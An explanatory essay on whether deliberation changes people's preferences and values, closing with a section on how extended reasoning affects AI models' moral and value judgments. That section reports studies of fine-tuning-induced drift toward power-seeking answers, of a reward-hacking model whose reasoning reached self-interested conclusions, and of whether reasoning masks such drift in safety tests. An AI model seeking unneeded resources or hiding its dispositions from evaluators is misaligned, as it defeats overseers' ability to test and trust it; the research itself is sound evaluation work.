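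Hardly anyone became a vegetarian. In the first study, the researchers checked the students who bought little meat afterwards and found one who seemed to have converted. Most of the fall came from many students buying slightly less. The students also did not simply act on a new belief, as the correlation between a student's view of factory farming and the share of her purchases that contained meat was only −0.13. In the follow-up, students who said that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical still bought it in 35 per cent of their larger purchases, compared with 50 per cent for the others.

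Other students probably had some influence. At the end of each discussion in the follow-up, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39 per cent did, but the share ranged from 5 per cent in one group to 79 per cent in another. One assistant described a student standing up and announcing that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. The researchers can't say how much of the effect came from the argument rather than from emotion or the other students.

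The change lasted for at least several weeks in the first study, but few students had records long enough to show whether it lasted longer. Jalil and colleagues tracked 215 students at Occidental College for a year, covering 49,289 lunches and dinners. Students who heard a talk on meat, climate change and health went from buying meat at about 58 per cent of meals to about 54 per cent. By the end of the year, the share had returned to roughly its starting level.

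The charity groups in the first study provide a small test of Singer's own argument. They read a later article in which he says it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. They were no more likely than the meat groups to think such spending unethical. Their agreement that they planned to avoid it averaged −0.33 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.04 for students who had not read the article. The researchers suggest that some students resented the challenge, or that they had learned how much Singer would count as a luxury.

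Professional ethicists have heard far more moral argument than students have. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that they behaved no better than other professors in such things as giving to charity, donating blood, replying to students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers and stealing library books. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is bad, but reported eating it about as often. These comparisons can't show what the professors would have been like without philosophy. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that professors follow their peers, or that any effect philosophy had on them came when they were undergraduates.

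### Arguments one cannot refute

The evidence that argument carries people to extreme conclusions therefore consists of individual stories. The primatologist Jane Goodall and Ingrid Newkirk, who co-founded the campaign group PETA, both say they gave up meat after reading Singer's *Animal Liberation*. Cliffipedia's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* reports that Singer's essay influenced William MacAskill, who read it in an undergraduate seminar and later helped to found the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to give much more to charity. These people surely did change their lives, but nobody collects stories from the thousands of students who read the same pages and changed nothing. A convert may also credit the argument for a change that had other causes. If the argument did transform one student in a class of a few hundred, however, the class average might not show it.

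The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks that resisting such arguments is often sensible. In an essay called *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in ways that historians reject. Alexander found Velikovsky's case convincing, then a rebuttal just as convincing, then the reply to the rebuttal convincing too. He concluded that being convinced by an argument in this field was no evidence that it was true, and that he should stick with what the experts believed.

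This reasoning about probabilities is sound. Suppose a woman thinks a claim is 5 per cent likely to be true, and that 90 per cent of true claims of this kind come with an argument she can't refute. If only 5 per cent of false claims do, hearing such an argument should raise her estimate to about 49 per cent. If 60 per cent of false claims do, it should rise only to about 7 per cent. So the strength of Alexander's case depends on how easily someone could make an equally good argument for a false claim. That is easy when the subject is one she can't check, when clever people compete to persuade her, or when she has heard only one side.

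The obvious objection is that people who followed this rule would have kept slavery. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. By his own account, he entered to win. After winning, he decided on the road to London that if what he had written was true, somebody should put an end to the slave trade. If he had deferred to the experts and customs of his day, he would have dropped the idea.

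Alexander partly accepts this. He is glad that some people take strange arguments seriously, because only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong, even though they are also more likely to become cranks or terrorists. That may work for a society, but it doesn't help someone who has just met an argument she can't refute and has to decide whether to take it seriously.

Clarkson's next step may be a better guide. He spent the following years interviewing sailors and collecting shackles and thumbscrews from the slave trade, so that people who would never read his essay could check its premises for themselves rather than trust his reasoning.

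## Does deliberation reveal values people already have, or make new ones?

Thomas Clarkson entered the Cambridge essay competition to win it and came away convinced that somebody should end the slave trade. Perhaps he had cared about other people's freedom all along, and writing the essay made him realize what that required of him. Or perhaps arguing for one answer gave him a new concern. He would probably have felt equally convinced either way, so we can't tell from his own account which happened.

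Researchers have three main views about what deliberation does in such cases. Timothy Wilson's work suggests that people have fairly stable evaluations but can distort them by putting them into words. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic think people largely build their preferences when asked about them. John Rawls and James Fishkin, in different ways, think the opinions that count are the ones people reach after careful thought.

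| View | What deliberation does | What we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Stable evaluations | Distorts a preference the person already had, at least if she can't easily put its basis into words | The change fades, and people regret choices they made in the meantime |
| Constructed preferences | Builds a preference from whatever the question brings to mind | Equivalent questions get different answers, and people have no earlier ranking to go back to |
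| Considered opinions | Replaces a hasty answer with a better informed one | People still endorse the new answer when they think again |

The last view is partly a claim about which opinions should count, so experiments alone can't refute it. A person may have been right to change her mind in a deliberative poll even if, three months later, she has forgotten why.

### Two ways of asking the same question

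Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, repeats a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research on preferences mostly supports the last umpire's view.

His main evidence comes from gambles. In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people at a Las Vegas casino two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets pay 9 chips on average, worth $2.25.

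People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, 88 per cent put a higher price on the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent still priced the long shot higher. Slovic calls this a preference reversal, because the same person ranks one bet higher when choosing and the other higher when setting a price.

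Such a person can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she thinks the long shot is worth $3 and the safer bet $2, but would rather have the safer bet. Someone could sell her the long shot for $3, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $2. She would then be a dollar poorer and hold neither bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments in 1979 to discredit the finding, using better incentives and experimenters who were not psychologists, and still found reversals. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced nearly two thirds of them to people overpricing the long shot. They argue that because a price is an amount of money, naming one draws attention to the amount a bet could pay. When researchers replaced money prizes with things such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

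The same thing happens with choices that seem to involve values. In a study by Julie Irwin, Slovic and others, 41 per cent of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Neither answer is obviously the true measure of how much they care about clean air.

Reversals disappeared in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. This shows that people can learn to give consistent answers, but not whether they discover a preference or form one. Slovic applies his view mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers and medical treatments. People probably already know whether they like something familiar, such as a breakfast they have eaten every morning for thirty years.

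If people do build their preferences, it matters how well they build them. Slovic therefore recommends methods that make the process open and logical, which brings his view close to Fishkin's. The main difference is that Slovic does not expect people to have an answer beforehand.

### How ratings move to fit a choice

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, tracked people's preferences as they made a decision. They asked 80 students in Los Angeles to imagine looking for a marketing job. Before seeing any offers, the students rated the desirability of features such as a private office or a long commute from −5 to +5. They also rated how much weight they would give to the office, commute, salary and holidays, from 0 to 8.

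After an unrelated task, the students received two offers from department store chains. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 less than the industry average and gave little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $800 more than the average and gave more holiday, but came with a cubicle and a 40-minute commute. One company was also in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. Splendor had the lively location for half of the students, and Bonnie's Best had it for the rest.

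Location largely determined which job the students chose. When Splendor had the better location, 92 per cent chose it, and when it had the worse one, 72 per cent chose Bonnie's Best. The students then rated the features again. Those who chose Splendor now rated private offices and short commutes higher than before, and high pay and long holidays lower, while the ratings of those who chose Bonnie's Best changed in the opposite direction. The weights they gave to the office, commute and holidays also shifted to favour the job they chose, but the weight on salary did not. The part of town a job is in doesn't affect how pleasant a private office is, but it seems to have changed how students rated one.

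Simon and his colleagues call these movements coherence shifts and explain them with a process called constraint satisfaction, in which a person's view of the features and her preference between the options influence each other. Suppose a student's reasons for Splendor are worth 10 points to her and her reasons for Bonnie's Best are worth 9. Suppose also that in each round of thought the leading job gains half of its lead and the other job loses the same amount. After one round the totals are 10.5 and 8.5, and after two they are 11.5 and 7.5. Splendor's lead has grown from 1 point to 4 without any new information. This may be why the students' confidence in their choice averaged over 4 out of 5, even though the two jobs had a similar balance of good and bad points.

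A second experiment tested whether the ratings shift before people commit. Another 80 students read the offers without the locations. The researchers told them to put off deciding because another company might buy one of the chains. While they waited, the students rated the features and then said which job they were leaning towards. Among those who eventually chose Bonnie's Best, about three quarters of the shift in desirability had happened by this point. The ratings of those who chose Splendor had hardly changed.

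This experiment is weaker evidence than the first because the researchers sorted students by the job they chose, and people's ratings vary a little from hour to hour. A student who happens to care more about pay that afternoon will both rate pay higher and choose the job that pays more, even if her choice has no effect on her ratings. In the first experiment, the researchers decided where each company was, and most students chose accordingly.

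Beliefs seem to shift in the same way. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (2001), Simon, Pham and colleagues gave students a libel case in which a software company blamed its collapse on a shareholder's message on an internet bulletin board. Some arguments were about facts, such as whether the message caused the collapse, and others were about policy, such as whether free speech online benefits society. The students' ratings of the arguments shifted to support one side before they gave a verdict. This happened even when the researchers had asked them only to memorise or understand the case. In earlier work, changing one argument had shifted people's ratings of all the others, including unrelated ones.

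### How long the shifts last

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues repeated the job experiment and asked for the ratings again after a delay. The table shows how far students' ratings leaned towards the job they chose, in points on the scale from −5 to +5.

| | Before the offers | Just after choosing | After the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 students, a week later | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
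| 82 students, first choice, up to 15 minutes later | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| The same 82, second choice, 10 minutes later | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

The researchers conclude that the shifts fade quickly, often within 15 minutes. The shifts from the second choice did fade that fast, but after the first choice the students as a group had barely moved back, because those who chose Bonnie's Best kept their new ratings. The evidence that the shifts disappear within a week comes from 28 people, whose importance ratings had not quite recovered. Before the offers, students gave equal weight to what would turn out to be the strong and weak points of their chosen job. Just after choosing, the gap was 1.3 points, and a week later it was still 0.4.

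Even so, Simon and colleagues provide some of the evidence that Wilson's account of the posters lacked. They had people's ratings from before the choice and found that later ratings moved most of the way back to them. They suggest that this may explain some regret, since the option that looked clearly better when people chose it goes back to looking only slightly better.

These experiments only partly match Wilson's explanation, however. The students' first ratings already leaned towards the job they later chose, and the shifts strengthened that leaning. For Wilson's explanation to hold, writing reasons must go further and make some women prefer a poster they would otherwise have left behind. The job experiments also count against the idea that people have no preferences until someone asks, because the students began with weak leanings, which deciding made look stronger than they were.

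People seem to use the same process to decide whether they think quickly or slowly. Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people choose between pairs of stocks using the predictions of four experts whose past accuracy they knew. Some were told to decide quickly and intuitively, and others to take their time and reflect. In both groups, a constraint-satisfaction model best described most people's choices. Those who took their time more often chose the stock that the experts' records favoured, so deliberation improved their answers without replacing the process. But the stock task had a correct answer, which a choice between two jobs may not have.

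### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

People use reasoning to support whichever option they currently favor, which is strange if reasoning exists to find the truth or the best option. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber propose that it evolved mainly to let people persuade one another and judge other people's arguments. A speaker who wants to convince someone needs arguments for her own side and can leave the objections to her listener. The listener needs to tell good arguments from bad ones to avoid being misled. On this theory, people should be biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments, and more careful when they evaluate arguments they disagree with.

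This predicts that people who reason alone will mostly collect support for what they already think. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested this prediction with the choice-blindness method. The researchers gave 237 people five logic problems and asked them to explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again, along with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from someone else. For one problem, the explanation was their own, and the researchers told them they had originally given a different answer.

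About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Of the other 108, 56 per cent rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 per cent of their arguments for right ones. Some of these rejections may reflect loyalty to the answer they thought they had given, since people in the Swedish experiments also adopted false answers as their own. But loyalty alone would not make them reject bad arguments more often than good ones. They seem to have been able to see the flaws all along, but did not look for them while they saw the argument as their own.

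The theory also predicts that people will reason better when they disagree. The best evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. About 10 per cent of people get this right alone. Mercier and Sperber report that about 80 per cent did in some experiments where people worked in groups. According to transcripts, most people changed their answer only after others had thoroughly convinced them, so they weren't just copying the cleverest member.

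Mercier's later review, *The Argumentative Theory*, uses the same idea to explain group polarization. When everyone already agrees, nobody has a reason to examine the arguments the group is pooling.

Critics doubt that people are as fair to others' arguments as the theory requires. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which people's existing beliefs affected their ratings of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. FORRT's atlas entry on this research, *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, lists one successful replication, in which people again preferred arguments that agreed with them but also rated good arguments above inconsistent ones.

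Mercier and Sperber have a partial answer. It is reasonable to need more convincing when a claim seems unlikely, and Mercier thinks much of the apparent bias comes from people producing objections after a fair first reading. Mercier and Sperber (2019) also mention an experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments much the same whether or not they trusted the source. But people in the political experiments were rating how good the arguments were, and their opinions still mattered more. Listeners are probably most objective about puzzles, where a good explanation can show everyone that an answer is right.

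Someone who understands the card puzzle can show the others that they are wrong, but nobody can show in the same way that a person should care more about clean air than about her computer. The success of groups at logic puzzles is therefore weak evidence that they choose better values, though disagreement may still help by making people defend their views against objections.

### When is a changed preference a better one?

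Suppose a woman prefers a different job after a week of deliberation. Whether this is an improvement depends on the standard we use.

We could ask her later how satisfied she is, as Wilson and colleagues did when they phoned the women who had taken posters home. This lets her judge for herself, but people can be satisfied for reasons unrelated to how well they chose.

We could ask whether the new preference lasts, since a lasting preference is a better guide to a career than one that fades within days. But Simon and colleagues think it is useful that coherence shifts fade, because a person can then make a hard choice without it binding her in later ones. A stable preference can also reflect poor judgement, and instability is often noise. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people rated the same moral scenarios on several occasions. Less than a fifth of the changes in ratings came from people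 who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds.

Better information is the least controversial standard, and it works well when the old preference was based on a mistake. But it can't help us choose between preferences based on the same facts. For example, students learned nothing new from the job offers about what a private office or a short commute is like, yet their ratings of such features shifted anyway.

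Consistency seems attractive because inconsistent people can lose money to anyone who notices, but coherence shifts also produce it. In the first job experiment, a statistic for how well the ratings and the choice fit together (maximum 1) rose from −0.22 to 0.48 as students decided. The fit improved only because the students had adjusted their views to suit a choice that the location had mostly settled.

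The remaining standard is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection, which is close to what Rawls meant by reflective equilibrium. This probably comes nearest to what people mean by their own values, but the process that produced a view can also lead a person to endorse it. In an earlier study of the libel case, people who had reached a verdict had trouble remembering how they had rated the arguments before, which makes it hard to compare an old view with a new one.

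These standards can conflict. *Positive Illusions* (2005) reports two studies that followed graduating students through a year of looking for work. The students overestimated how consistent their preferences had been, and those with this illusion felt less distress during the search, were more satisfied with the result and received more job offers. They did well by the standard of satisfaction but were mistaken about their own consistency, and some might not have endorsed their choices if they had seen how much their preferences had changed. The studies can't show that the illusion caused the good results, since a cheerful and confident person might both overlook her inconsistencies and do well in interviews. If it did, a careers adviser would have to choose between telling students the truth and making them happier.

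The best standard seems to be whether people are better informed and still endorse the change after some time has passed. The case for calling a change an improvement would be strongest if a woman knew more than she did before, had seen her old answers and the reasons for them, and still preferred the new job a few months later.

### Telling a changed value from a changed belief

Most of these experiments can't show whether deliberation changed a value, because they record only an overall rating or a single choice. Simon and his colleagues improved on this by measuring desirability and importance separately, but both changed at once. Even a separate rating can combine values with expectations. Someone who comes to dislike cubicles may care more about quiet than before, or may only expect more noise. Few studies check whether a change affects decisions about other things.

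Suppose researchers want to know whether deliberating about cars can make people care more about the climate. They could do it like this:

1. A month beforehand, everyone answers factual questions about cars and emissions, with a prize for accuracy. They also choose between many pairs of invented cars whose price, emissions, space and looks vary at random, so that the researchers can estimate how much weight each person gives to each feature. Finally, they make choices about holidays, home heating and giving to charity.
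2. The researchers divide people at random into three groups. One reads a fact sheet, another reads the same sheet and then deliberates for an hour, and the last does an unrelated task.
3. Everyone repeats all the measures straight afterwards and again two months later. Each pair of cars comes with its fuel costs and emissions stated, so that people don't have to guess them.

The table shows what each kind of change should look like.

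| What changed | Factual answers | Weight on emissions | Holidays, heating and charity | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A belief about cars | Change | Same | Same | Lasts if people remember the fact |
| The weight on emissions in cars only | Same | Changes | Same | May last |
| A value | Same | Changes | Change too | Lasts |
| A temporary shift to fit a choice | May change | Moves to favour the car just chosen | Same | Mostly fades |

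Comparing the group that deliberated with the group that only read would separate the effect of thinking from the effect of the facts. If deliberation had the effect that Albarracin and Shavitt consider typical, about 0.22 standard deviations, the study would need around 325 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Effects on heating and holidays would probably be smaller, so detecting them would take more people.

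New beliefs could still explain a change in behavior. Someone who comes to believe that warming will harm her grandchildren may fly less, turn down the heating and buy a smaller car without caring about anything new. The researchers could ask about that belief too, but anyone who thinks, like Stigler and Becker, that tastes stay the same could always suggest another belief that had changed. Still, if people who deliberated were living differently a year later and the obvious beliefs had not changed, a change in what they care about would be the simpler explanation.

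## Do AI models make different value judgments when they reason longer?

Extended reasoning changes some of an AI model's answers about right and wrong, but it is harder to say what we can learn about the model from those changes. Researchers would need hundreds of participants and at least two months to tell a changed value from a changed belief in people. With a model, they can do part of this work in a day by switching extended reasoning on and off. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026.

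An expressed judgment is a model's answer to a moral question, such as that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" to mean a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. A model's dispositions depend on its parameters, which reasoning doesn't change, so the next user gets the same model.

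Simon and colleagues had to wait a week to find out whether students' ratings of job offers had gone back to where they started. There is no need to wait with a model, because a change that comes only from reasoning ends with the conversation unless someone saves the text and shows it to the model again or uses it for training. None of the studies of reasoning did this, so it is more useful to ask whether the answers a model gives after reasoning are a good guide to its dispositions.

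### Verdicts, and the reasons given for them

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos, and current issues such as autonomous weapons. For each scenario, a model gave a yes-or-no verdict, one of six labels for its ethical approach, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties), and an explanation of two or three sentences. Madur asked each question three times with reasoning and three times without, and compared the majority answers.

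| | Average reasoning (tokens) | Verdict changed | Ethical label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The models are hard to compare because their reasoning ranged from about 25 words (33 tokens) to about 2,000 (2,639 tokens). Claude's reasoning was shorter than the explanation it then had to write. The two models that reasoned longest changed the most verdicts, but Gemini reasoned six times as long as GPT-5.5 and changed far fewer. Comparing five models from five companies can't show whether longer reasoning causes more changes. Gemini's reasoning couldn't be turned off completely, so Madur compared minimal reasoning with slightly more.

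Some of these answers would have changed even without longer reasoning. When a model answered three times in the same setting, its verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its labels on 4 to 22. Taking the majority answer reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If a model's verdicts vary on seven scenarios, chance alone could reverse the majority on four or five of them in another round. Reasoning probably did change some of DeepSeek's and Qwen's verdicts, but the other three models' verdict changes could be mostly noise, and so could many of the label changes. A second round of answers without reasoning would have shown how many answers change by chance.

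The labels are also only the models' own descriptions of their approach. Madur searched the reasoning text for words typical of each ethical theory. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, the theory with the most such words matched the label at least 90 per cent of the time. Claude's label matched 24 per cent of the time, but only 25 of its 286 reasoning texts contained any of the words.

The changes had no common direction. DeepSeek chose the utilitarian label slightly more often after reasoning (48 per cent against 43), GPT-5.5 chose both the utilitarian and the deontological labels slightly more often, and the other three models barely changed. As with people, there is no sign that reflection reliably favours utilitarian answers in these models.

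Across all 100 scenarios, the five models agreed about as often with reasoning as without it. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without reasoning, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without it and 6.7 with it. But Madur picked these scenarios because the models had disagreed, and some of that disagreement would probably have disappeared if the models had been asked again, even without reasoning. On four of the other 79 scenarios, one model disagreed with the rest only when the models reasoned.

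Madur also wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, changing only details such as a person's race, religion or age. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten without reasoning and on one with reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Qwen went from two to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. Madur thinks this makes reasoning a defensible default where fairness matters. That may be right, but the evidence is three models improving by one or two scenarios each.

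*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) also found that reasoning changed what models said about a case more than what they chose to do. Each model read about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B had drunk heavily, smoked, taken drugs or eaten badly, and Patient A had not. The model rated how responsible Patient B was for the behaviour, for the illness and for missing out on the kidney. In a related version, it chose whether to give the kidney to A, to B or to one of them at random.

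The researchers tested seven models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, five of them rated Patient B as more responsible, mainly for the illness and for missing out on the kidney. The average rise was more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale in Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash. In Claude Opus and Gemini Flash-Lite, the ratings stayed about the same or fell slightly.

Reasoning raised Patient B's score for responsibility but did not change the models' choice of patient accordingly. The models mostly chose at random, whether or not they reasoned first, while 68 per cent of people in an earlier study gave the kidney to Patient A. In terms of the scores and weights from the car example, the weight of responsibility in the decision stayed close to zero.

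Across all the tests, models with reasoning chose Patient A 9 per cent of the time, and models without it did so 25 per cent of the time. Reasoning may not explain that gap, because the second group includes models that have no reasoning mode. One of these, Llama 4 Scout, chose Patient A almost every time.

When a model rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose at random, it usually acknowledged the responsibility in its reasoning text and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable commitment to equal treatment. The best evidence for this is that the choice stayed the same with reasoning on and off. The reasoning text is weaker evidence, since people in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made.

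Of the studies, this one comes closest to measuring an action, but no patient's treatment depended on the answer. It also compared some reasoning with none, so it can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

### Which values gain

Shalom Schwartz sorts values into ten types and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring types tend to go together, and opposite types tend to conflict. For example, someone who loves novelty will often find it hard to keep to custom.

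| Region of the circle | Values | Opposite region |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought), stimulation (novelty and excitement) | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence), power (status and control) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to us), universalism (concern for all people and nature) | Self-enhancement |

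The tenth type, hedonism, means the pursuit of pleasure and lies between stimulation and achievement.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, placed 106 models on this map. They used 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, work and family. When asked how important friends are, for example, a model scored 1 for "very important", 0.66 for "rather important", 0.33 for "not very important" and 0 for "not at all important". Five AI models had grouped the questions by the values they reflect, and each tested model's score for a value came from its answers to the questions in that group. To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared direct answers with answers to the same questions followed by the words "Let's think step by step".

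On average, reasoning raised the score for hedonism by 0.056 and for achievement by 0.047, and lowered the score for power by 0.014. Neighbouring answers to the question about friends are about a third of a point apart, so a rise of 0.056 is like one answer in six moving up a step. Zhang and colleagues describe the overall shift as towards order, achievement and tradition. This description is loose, because it omits hedonism, which gained most, and because power, which is closely related to achievement, fell.

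The way the five models sorted the questions is another reason for caution. All five put the question about friends under stimulation and conformity, although benevolence seems the obvious place for it. If other questions are also misplaced, a higher conformity score may only mean that a model rated friendship more highly.

The shifts may not carry over to other questions either. The researchers predicted that, in a small Llama model, reasoning would be the easiest way to shift the scores for universalism and security. The scores shifted by 0.37 and 0.32 on the original questions but by less than 0.05 on a second dataset, though a real change in a value should appear on both.

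Reasoning also reduced the effect of the situation described in the prompt on the answers by about 12 per cent overall. The effects of economic pressure, social norms and hierarchy weakened, while the effect of risk grew by 13 per cent. The step-by-step prompt usually produces a short passage of reasoning, much less than newer models generate, and the researchers measured only answers to survey questions.

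A model's apparent values can also depend on the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five small models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should tell others about a health condition. In the short version, the model only picked an action. Choosing to disclose the condition counted in favour of values such as honesty and courage, while choosing to keep quiet counted in favour of values such as privacy and independence. The researchers ranked the values from these choices with an algorithm that game companies use to rate individual players from team results. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it ranked highest, and the researchers ranked the values by how early they appeared.

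Rankings from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments were more similar to each other than either was to rankings from five. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences made them somewhat more consistent.

The two versions differ in more than length, since one asks for a choice and the other for an ordered list of arguments, so this result may not mean that small models lack settled values. The Las Vegas gamblers also ranked bets differently depending on whether they chose between them or priced them. Nair and Wang studied longer answers rather than longer reasoning before an answer, and they measured only what models wrote, not what they did.

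### What reasoning does after harmful training

Kaplan deliberately changed a model's dispositions, then tested whether its answers revealed the change. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, which is small and open and lets users switch off its reasoning. Kaplan fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. One version received only correct answers. In the others, subtly harmful advice made up between 1 and 100 per cent of the answers. Earlier research had found that this kind of training can make models misbehave on unrelated subjects.

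To check for this, Kaplan wrote 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would take resources, access or independence that its task did not need. Another AI model sorted the replies, counting only clear refusals as good. The table shows the percentage of replies that were not clear refusals, and the percentage of harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
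|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 12.1 | 15.5 |
| Self-interest, reasoning off | 12.2 | 16.9 | 27.2 | 42.6 | 48.3 | 55.2 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 0 | 8 | 25 | 42 | 51 | 54 |

With reasoning on, a Qwen model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful looked almost the same as one trained on only correct advice. With reasoning off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice fell short on 43 per cent of the self-interest questions, compared with 12 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, behaved much like Qwen with reasoning off.

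Kaplan then varied how long the model reasoned by stopping it after a fixed number of tokens and making it answer. The first two rows of the next table show the drift, which is the gap in percentage points between a model with harmful training and the one trained only on correct advice.

| Reasoning allowed (tokens) | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 75% harmful training | 21 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
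| Drift, 100% harmful training | 40 | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| Good answers after correct training | 84% | 94% | 95% | 97% |

About 190 words of reasoning removed most of the drift at 75 per cent and half of it at 100 per cent, and longer reasoning added little. The limit cut off more than 80 per cent of the short runs before they finished, so even incomplete reasoning reduced the drift.

The model's answers seemed to drift slightly more when it reached a limit than when it finished reasoning by itself, so the longest reasoning may carry more of the harmful training into the answer. But Kaplan made this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference could be chance. Hard questions might also lead to both long reasoning and bad answers. The result still affects how to read the first table, because in those experiments Kaplan discarded any attempt that ran out of tokens and asked again. The figures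 with reasoning on may therefore be a little too favourable.

### Correcting a disposition or hiding it

Kaplan's claim that reasoning "hides" the drift could mean that the model reasons its way to a self-interested conclusion and then gives an acceptable answer. In research that Kaplan cites, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in 40 to 80 per cent of the misaligned responses of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Kaplan found it in only 6 of 349 replies from the model with 75 per cent harmful training. The opposite was more common in the model with entirely harmful training, where 22 of 335 replies had acceptable reasoning followed by a bad answer.

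The text therefore shows little sign of concealment, although it may not record everything that produced the answer. Kaplan mainly means that testing the model with reasoning on would miss the effects of the training. To check this, Kaplan measured the model's internal activity along a direction that other researchers had linked to seeking power, as the model processed a prompt and before it began reasoning. At 75 per cent harmful training, this measure had moved 71 per cent of the way to its value at 100 per cent. But the measure is not specific to harm. Training on correct advice alone moved it about twice as far as adding the harmful content moved it further, and did so without making the answers worse.

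If reasoning corrects the drift, it might do so by giving the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Or the fine-tuning examples, which contained no reasoning, may have mostly changed how the model answers directly. Kaplan tested this by replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or one repeated sentence. When 75 per cent of the training examples were harmful, the drift fell from 23 points to 15 with filler and to 5 with real reasoning. This suggests that part of the reduction comes from having a reasoning phase at all, even one with no real reasoning in it. But the filler's effect was clearly distinguishable from chance in only one of four comparisons.

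Reasoning improves every version of the model, including the one with only correct training, so part of the effect may be unrelated to the harmful advice. By a rough calculation from Kaplan's figures, reasoning removed about 72 per cent of the bad answers both from the model with correct training (12.2 to 3.4) and from the model with entirely harmful training (55.2 to 15.5). At 75 per cent harmful training, it removed about 89 per cent (42.6 to 4.6). A general improvement could therefore explain the whole effect when all the training was harmful, but at 75 per cent there seems to be an additional effect.

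Kaplan treats a model's answers without reasoning as showing what training did, which resembles Timothy Wilson's view of people's first reactions. The opposite view, closer to James Fishkin's, would be that we should judge the model by its answers after reasoning. There is less need to choose between these views for a model, because the same parameters produce good answers with reasoning and bad ones without it, and both tendencies are stable. We can say that the model has a disposition to answer badly when it does not reason first.

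The practical difference is that the protection lasts only while the model is reasoning. Operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save money, and a model that passed its safety tests with reasoning on could then behave quite differently. Kaplan therefore recommends testing models with reasoning on and with it off, which seems right even if reasoning does correct the answers.

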